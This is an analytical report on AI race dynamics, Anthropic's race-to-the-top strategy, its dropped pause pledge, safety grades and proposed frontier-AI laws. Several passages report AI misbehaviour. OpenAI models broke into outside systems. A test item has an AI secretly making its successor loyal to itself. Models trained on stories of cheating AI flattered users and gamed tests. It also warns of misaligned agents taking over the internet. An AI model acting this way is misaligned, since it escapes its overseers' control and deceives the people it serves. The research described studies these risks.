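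None of these figures shows how fast AI would be improving without Anthropic. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and OpenAI would probably be automating its research even if Anthropic didn't exist, though perhaps with less urgency. How Anthropic uses its faster research also matters, since it would be a very different competitor if it put most of the gain into safety than if it put it into capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

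## Does a cautious competitor make the race safer?

Amodei accepts that a leading AI company speeds up its rivals, but he thinks Anthropic has also made them more careful. If the added caution is large enough, people are safer with Anthropic in the race even though AI companies are moving faster.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, so he objects to thinking of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds. He and his co-founders wanted to lower those odds across the industry, so that total risk would be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

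Amodei calls this the *race to the top*. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and analyses of risk that help the public judge the industry. He describes hiring in most detail. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

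The hiring story is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them for the same reason will want to fix the problem. But Amodei is the only source for the story, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. A rival could also respond by announcing a practice and doing little to implement it.

Customers probably put the least pressure on AI developers to reduce the most serious risks. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its records, because the bank would be harmed by a leak. It has far less reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to help someone start a pandemic, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

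Amodei also concedes a "real tension". A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is evidence of good intentions, but it can't show that total risk is lower, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

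### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure that Amodei hopes to counteract. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

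A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams begin with full precautions. One of them trims its precautions slightly to improve its chance of winning, the others do the same, and this continues until a better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. If there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they stop at

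s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the winner less safe. A higher μ makes it safer, because when skill decides the race a team gains little by cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
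| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a leader who can see a rival just behind will cut precautions to stay in front, and has less reason to do so when it can't see any rivals. When every team has full information, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

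Real developers know a lot about each other, since they can test each other's products. Secrecy would not be an easy solution, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

All the teams in this model dislike disaster equally, so none of them resembles a safety-focused developer. But we can apply the same rules to a leader that refuses to cut its precautions. If the leader above did this with its lead of 0.3, its only rival could win with safety just under 0.7 and would have no reason to go lower. The careful team would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to about 30%.

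If a third team is only 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other, the winner keeps a safety level of just 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. Refusing to race therefore helps against one rival but can backfire when several are close together, as the leading developers are today. The percentages are extreme because teams in the model can abandon all precautions, but the reversal matters for any company thinking of stopping alone.

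### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in pairs in a race game. The analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would finish.

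The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so those findings are more tentative.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, the player in front was less likely to switch to Unsafe than the one behind, but this result was barely statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis it was not significant.

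These findings partly support Amodei, because a player who behaves safely seems to make the opponent behave more safely. They also fit his concession, because if falling behind makes people reckless, a careful company that takes the lead may cause its rivals to take more risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread. Unlike Armstrong's model, it includes players who start safely and then copy their opponent. This cautious strategy did best when selection was strong and recklessness could lead to large losses. When the possible losses were small, players who were always unsafe did better.

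The setbacks in this game hit only the player who took the risk. An AI catastrophe could hit everyone, so a reckless developer would bear little of the total harm. That is closer to the case where caution loses. A law that made developers pay for the damage they cause would move them closer to the case where caution wins, at least for accidents that leave survivors who can sue.

### When does a careful entrant reduce the danger?

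Suppose a careless company leads, and its AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company then enters, whose AI would have a 10% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk falls to 15%. But the tighter race may lead both companies to test less. If that raises the risk from each by a fifth, the overall risk is 18%, which is still lower than before the careful company entered. If it raises the risk from each by more than a third, the overall risk is above 20%, and people would have been safer without the careful company.

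In general, let p be the careless company's risk, q the careful company's and w the careful company's chance of winning. Entry does harm once the race raises everyone's risk by more than

w(p − q) / [p − w(p − q)].

The table gives this limit when the careless company's risk is 20%.

| Careful company's risk | Wins 25% of the time | Wins 50% | Wins 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
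| 10% | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| 2% | 29% | 82% | 208% |

A company that is safer than its rival can make the race more dangerous and still lower the overall risk. If it is only slightly safer, almost any worsening of the race outweighs the benefit. A much safer company can offset far more, particularly if it usually wins, which is the best argument for a safety-focused developer to stay in front.

If there were also a race to the top, competition could add more risk before entry did harm. If the careless company copied enough good practices to cut its own risk from 20% to 16%, the average risk would be 13%, and the tighter race would have to raise everyone's risk by 54% to cancel the benefit of entry.

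But the calculation assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If both companies build dangerous systems and their accidents are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, even if competition makes neither of them less careful. The entrant then helps only if it gets its rival's risk down to about 11%. This version may be more realistic, since several developers now release similar models within months of each other. Amodei would reply that well-built AI is one of the best defences against carelessly built AI, which would lower the total risk.

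Nobody has measured how likely each company's AI is to cause a catastrophe, how much Anthropic's presence has made others hurry, or how much less careful those others would be without its example. It's also unclear which careless company would have led the race without Anthropic, since OpenAI itself began as a safety project. Developers could help a little by publishing how long they test each model, so outsiders could see whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch.

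### What rivals and lawmakers copied

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. The policy linked the precautions a model needs to the dangerous things it can do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

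Lawmakers then took up the idea. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and "system cards" that describe their models' abilities and risks. These laws matter more than voluntary imitation because they also apply to companies that would not follow Anthropic's example on their own.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety policies. The group now called METR was promoting the same kind of policy in 2023. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at a second summit in Seoul six months later. Some version of the practice would probably have spread without Anthropic, perhaps later or with less detail. The laws also let companies decide how much risk is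 acceptable, so a developer can comply even if its framework is weak.

A dispute in early 2026 was a harder test of the race to the top. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement gave the military a lot of latitude.

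Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so Amodei is right that customers will sometimes choose a company for its principles. But these customers were people choosing a chatbot, and the buyer whose behaviour Anthropic wanted to limit went to a competitor the same day.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to halt further scaling or deployment if a model approached certain dangerous thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise seems to have had some effect, since Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put in place the stronger safeguards it had promised for its next level of risk. He also thinks the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

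On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

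This is the case of the third team close behind the second, and the argument is serious. But under the new policy, Anthropic says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company with a big lead loses little by waiting. A promise to pause would matter most in a close race, when the new policy no longer requires a delay. The policy also gives Anthropic a reason to get ahead so that it can slow down, and by Amodei's own account, being ahead accelerates everyone else.

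In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee defended the change. The employee pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but it does less to support the idea of a race to the top. Rivals have little reason to match a promise that its maker can withdraw when it becomes burdensome, and some recruits may have joined because they thought the promise was firmer than it was.

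The company replaced the promise with a greater emphasis on openness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. METR found mistakes in those reports that the company then had to answer for in public. Outside review therefore puts some pressure on the company, but reviewers can't stop a training run.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies were to blame for the race because they had resisted laws that would have made their promises binding on everyone. He singled out Anthropic because it had always talked the most about safety. His criticism seems largely right about the industry, though Anthropic did endorse California's law before it passed.

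### The AI Safety Index

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also grades the companies. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers assessed nine developers on 37 indicators. The scores run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers how well a company has prepared to keep very capable AI under control.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
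| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Anthropic came first, as its supporters would expect. But if its example were improving its rivals, their grades should be rising. Of the seven rivals with an earlier grade, one improved, two stayed the same and four got worse. This doesn't refute the idea that Anthropic influences its rivals, since reviewers may have become stricter and the rivals might have done even worse without Anthropic. But it does put the burden of proof on those who think the influence is strong.

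Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had therefore already made a similar move by the time Anthropic made its promise depend on its lead, and the companies were hardly raising each other's safety standards.

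The grades deserve some caution. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its fears. The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, which favours companies that publish a lot. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users choose their own safeguards. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

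In the index, Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 0.38 points, and both have a D+ for existential safety. Its lead over xAI is about five times as large. Grades aren't probabilities, but they suggest that the result of the worked example depends heavily on whom Anthropic displaces. If it mostly takes researchers and customers from OpenAI, the gain in safety may be small, and a slightly more frantic race could cancel it. If it keeps a company like xAI from leading, it could make the race much more frantic and still reduce risk overall.

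### What happened when OpenAI stopped

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on its own, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October and described the pause in November in "Managing frontier AI risk". It had already paused some training in the summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Altman as saying this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

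As a result of the autumn pause, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The pause caused no obvious commercial damage. On 29 September, while training was still on hold, the company launched a range of new products. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

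A leading developer can evidently stop for eleven days without falling out of the race, though companies often talk as if any pause would be ruinous. But eleven days is short, OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and a security failure had given it little choice. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. The pause shows that a company can repair a fault under pressure, but not that one would give up months of progress to prevent a fault that hasn't happened yet.

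Anthropic is now trying something closer to that by delaying training of its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If the company is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, it could lose as much progress in two months as it would have lost in four before. But Anthropic is, in a critic's words, "currently winning that AI race", so the delay tests the new policy under the easiest conditions. How rivals used the time won't be clear until well into 2027.

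### Attempts to slow everyone down

Many people at these companies now say that nobody can solve the problem alone. The July staff letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wanted an international effort to produce the tools for pacing AI. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and the letter isn't binding.

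In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the most careful company has no such plan, copying its practices won't be enough to make its rivals safe.

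Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

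Like Christiano, Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little a few years ago but is worthwhile now. He believes an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block their training, release or use inside the company. Evaluators would work within every frontier developer. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another measure would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

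Until Congress acts, these principles apply only to Anthropic, which follows some of them voluntarily. For example, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to improve future models. If each generation took four months, this would add at most about 12% to the time between generations, and probably less, because older models can do research during the wait. The wait mainly helps by giving Anthropic time to find problems before a model starts to influence its successors.

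Amodei says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can endanger the public. This is hard to reconcile with relying on the race to the top. Good examples can raise the industry's average, but the worst developer may matter more than the average one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but objects to letting the industry, and Amodei in particular, decide the pace. The two men largely agree on the need for laws.

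**The White House accord.** On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short agreement on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". It has four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

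The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

Even full compliance with the accord wouldn't end the race. Every company could have excellent auditors and a diligent board committee and still feel that it must launch before the others. The accord doesn't cover speed, which no company can settle alone. It does provide for regular meetings between the companies, which might help them trust each other more, lowering what Armstrong calls enmity.

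By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet". None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is also the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

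Such a law would bind careless developers as well as careful ones, at least in the United States. No company can do that by setting an example. But Trump opposes new AI rules. The public affairs scholar Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies technology policy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

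The SAFE AI Act may also come too late. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028.

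## Do developers' warnings reduce the danger or add to it?

Congress is more likely to pass such a law if lawmakers believe the people asking for it, some of whom run the companies it would regulate. Many accelerationists say these people are stirring up fear for profit. Another worry is that even honest warnings can backfire by attracting money to the AI race or by giving AI models bad examples to learn from.

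### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

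Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what it would do later.

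Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

The other side replied quickly. On 10 September, Jensen Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Amodei published his call for pacing two days later. On 14 September, President Trump wrote six posts about AI and called it a hoax "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) also quotes him accusing Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".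 The same day, Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a technology conference, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*).

In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September, Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% and called the warnings "irresponsible", though Dina notes that he did not call the fears a hoax on stage. He said the warnings made no sense coming from the people building AI, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but added that he didn't know what those were (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). This reasoning only works for someone who already agrees that the warnings make no sense. Coxon had offered another explanation, that people build something they fear because they expect a less careful rival to build it otherwise.

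### Do the companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Andreessen had made a similar charge in 2023, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the bans shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen cast sincere campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

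Regulation can help big companies because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. But the main duties in California's 2025 law apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks complained that state rules were damaging start-ups, but hardly any start-ups are that large. Companies just above the threshold would have the best grounds for complaint.

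The two leading developers have also backed quite different rules:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who would bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed): safety plans and liability | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, after winning weaker enforcement | Opposed it | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
| California's SB 53 (2025, now law): published safety frameworks | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Mostly the largest developers |
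| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | Opposed it | Had asked Washington to override state AI laws | People whom state laws would protect |
| Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters (2026) | Opposed it | Supported it | Victims who could no longer sue |

Anthropic's record doesn't fit Sacks's charge very well, because the safety laws it supported apply mainly to itself and companies of its own size. Its support for strict chip export controls fits better, since those hurt its Chinese rivals, along with Nvidia. Karpf argues that Anthropic only calls for regulation that gives it an advantage, such as making everyone adopt the tests and audits it already has. Such rules would add little expense for Anthropic. But a company that sincerely thought a test was important would also adopt it first and then ask others to follow, so this pattern doesn't show whether Anthropic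 is seeking an advantage or acting out of concern for safety.

A limit on the speed of progress could help Anthropic more than a ceiling on how capable anyone's models may be. Suppose a rival is two steps behind and every company advances four steps a year. The rival needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If a law holds everyone to two steps a year, the rival needs a year, so the leader's advantage in time doubles even though the leader advances more slowly. Under a ceiling, rivals could catch up while the leader waited. Lawmakers who want to test Anthropic's motives could ask whether it would accept a ceiling.

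Huang says the companies are "not asking for more laws" and want "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Much of this is wrong about Anthropic, whose five principles for legislation would let the government block a model's training or release. But Huang has a point about competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, because such agreements raise prices. Developers that agreed to slow down might save billions of dollars on training while still selling their existing models. They may need an exemption from that law for safety agreements, but a regulator would have to watch how they used it.

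OpenAI's record supports Huang more directly. In March 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, and the Illinois bill would have protected it from some lawsuits. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told it that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

Trump and Sacks also contradict each other. Trump asked why AI companies want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thinks they want it because it will make them richer.

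### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics see the warnings as part of a push to make the products "seem all-powerful". The two leading companies were both planning to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and OpenAI was preparing one, at reported valuations of nearly $2 trillion and over $1 trillion respectively. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying that their talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing".

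The timing gives some support to the idea that the companies' warnings are tied to their plans to sell shares, since they strengthened the warnings in the same month that they announced their filings. They grew even more worried after the summer, but by then models from both companies had broken into real computer systems, which was a good reason to worry. Legg and Altman also published their fears long before the plans to sell shares, in 2011 and 2015, when neither had a product to sell. The plans may help explain how forcefully the companies speak, but they can't explain where the beliefs came from.

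It isn't clear that fear attracts investors. RTL Today reports that September's alarm made stocks fall. A warning in a company's listing documents is weak evidence of sincerity, because investors can sue a company for omitting a serious risk but can rarely sue it for exaggerating one. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was also reportedly telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion.

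Researchers who have no company to take public have similar worries. In a 2022 survey of people who had published machine learning research, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. They could all be wrong, but marketing by two companies wouldn't explain their answers.

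### Do warnings speed up the race?

The founding of OpenAI shows that fear of AI can lead people to build it. There is little evidence beyond such examples. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and private investment in generative AI rose about eightfold, to roughly $25 billion. But ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, and a product with 100 million users would probably have attracted investors without any warning. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects, though a study could try, for example by showing investors the same company's plans with and without a warning about extinction.

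The effect on talent is just as hard to measure. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Anthropic's reputation for caution added people to the AI race if those recruits would otherwise have stayed at universities, but not if they would have worked at OpenAI.

Two older cases suggest that a warning's effect depends on its content. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The first American research funding was tiny, but fear of a German bomb later drove the Manhattan Project. Germany turned out not to be close to building one. In 1974 a group of biologists warned about the possible dangers of combining DNA from different species and asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments. Most did, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules.

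Szilard and Einstein's warning that an enemy might build the bomb first was a reason to hurry, whereas the biologists' warning that anyone's experiment might go wrong was a reason for everyone to wait. AI developers often give both warnings at once. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pressing ahead. Two cases don't prove a rule, and biologists in 1974 had much less money at stake than AI developers do. Still, a developer that wants to slow the race should probably talk less about its rivals.

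There is better evidence that warnings affect politics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon's post than in the whole previous year. The day after the post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Three weeks after it, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. Trump had just called the danger a hoax, but he was now asking companies to check that they could control their models. The break-ins probably contributed to this change as well.

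### Can stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about AI, such as news reports and science fiction about computers that kill people. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that models might pick up the idea that AI systems deceive people and seek power, and then act that way, which is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If this happens, every published warning, including reports like this one, could add slightly to the problem.

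Models can learn behaviour from descriptions alone. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements saying that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it sometimes answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested something closer to Turner's worry. They trained some models on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tests, and others on documents saying that it doesn't. The models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and cheat, though further training removed the worst of this behaviour.

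In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled study that trained models from scratch. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most writing about AI, along with writing about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9% of the main training data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, with AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations in one set and well in the other.

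They then gave the models thousands of situations and two possible actions for each, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. Some questions came from articles and matched the invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching document. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

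| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make small models choose worse. Adding more bad examples had a much weaker effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions the added documents did not cover.

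The results changed after all four models received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with added bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, some other ways of adding the bad documents did cause a lasting increase in misalignment.

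These models are tiny by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from running an agent inside a company. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 51% may reflect the lack of a preference more than malice. The error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not repeated training runs, which would have been expensive, so chance variation in training could account for some of the smaller differences.

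The filter also removed nearly everything about AI, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from developers' warnings. Their share is probably tiny. A 10,000-word essay by a developer such as Amodei is about 13,000 tokens. The researchers added 5 billion tokens of bad examples to the main stage of training alone, as much text as about 380,000 such essays.

Developers also have a much better remedy than silence, which is to add good examples to the training data. Adding them in only the last tenth of the main training captured most of the benefit. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. If a warning isn't published, the people who would have read it can't protect themselves so easily.

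### Money on the other side

Nvidia has at least as much at stake as the companies Huang criticises. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. A slowdown that cut those sales by a tenth would cost the company nearly $11 billion a quarter. Huang told Axios (2026) in July that he had pressed Washington to ignore "science fiction" about AI. If having a product to launch makes someone's warnings suspect, the same doubt applies to Huang, because Nvidia released its own software for confining AI agents in the same month that he complained about cybersecurity.

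Basu thinks Trump sees the AI boom, with its data centres and rising share prices, as his own political achievement, and the safety campaign as an attempt to take it from him.

The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. So one leader of OpenAI was paying to fight regulation while another warned of the danger. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms and that the groups favouring safety did well.

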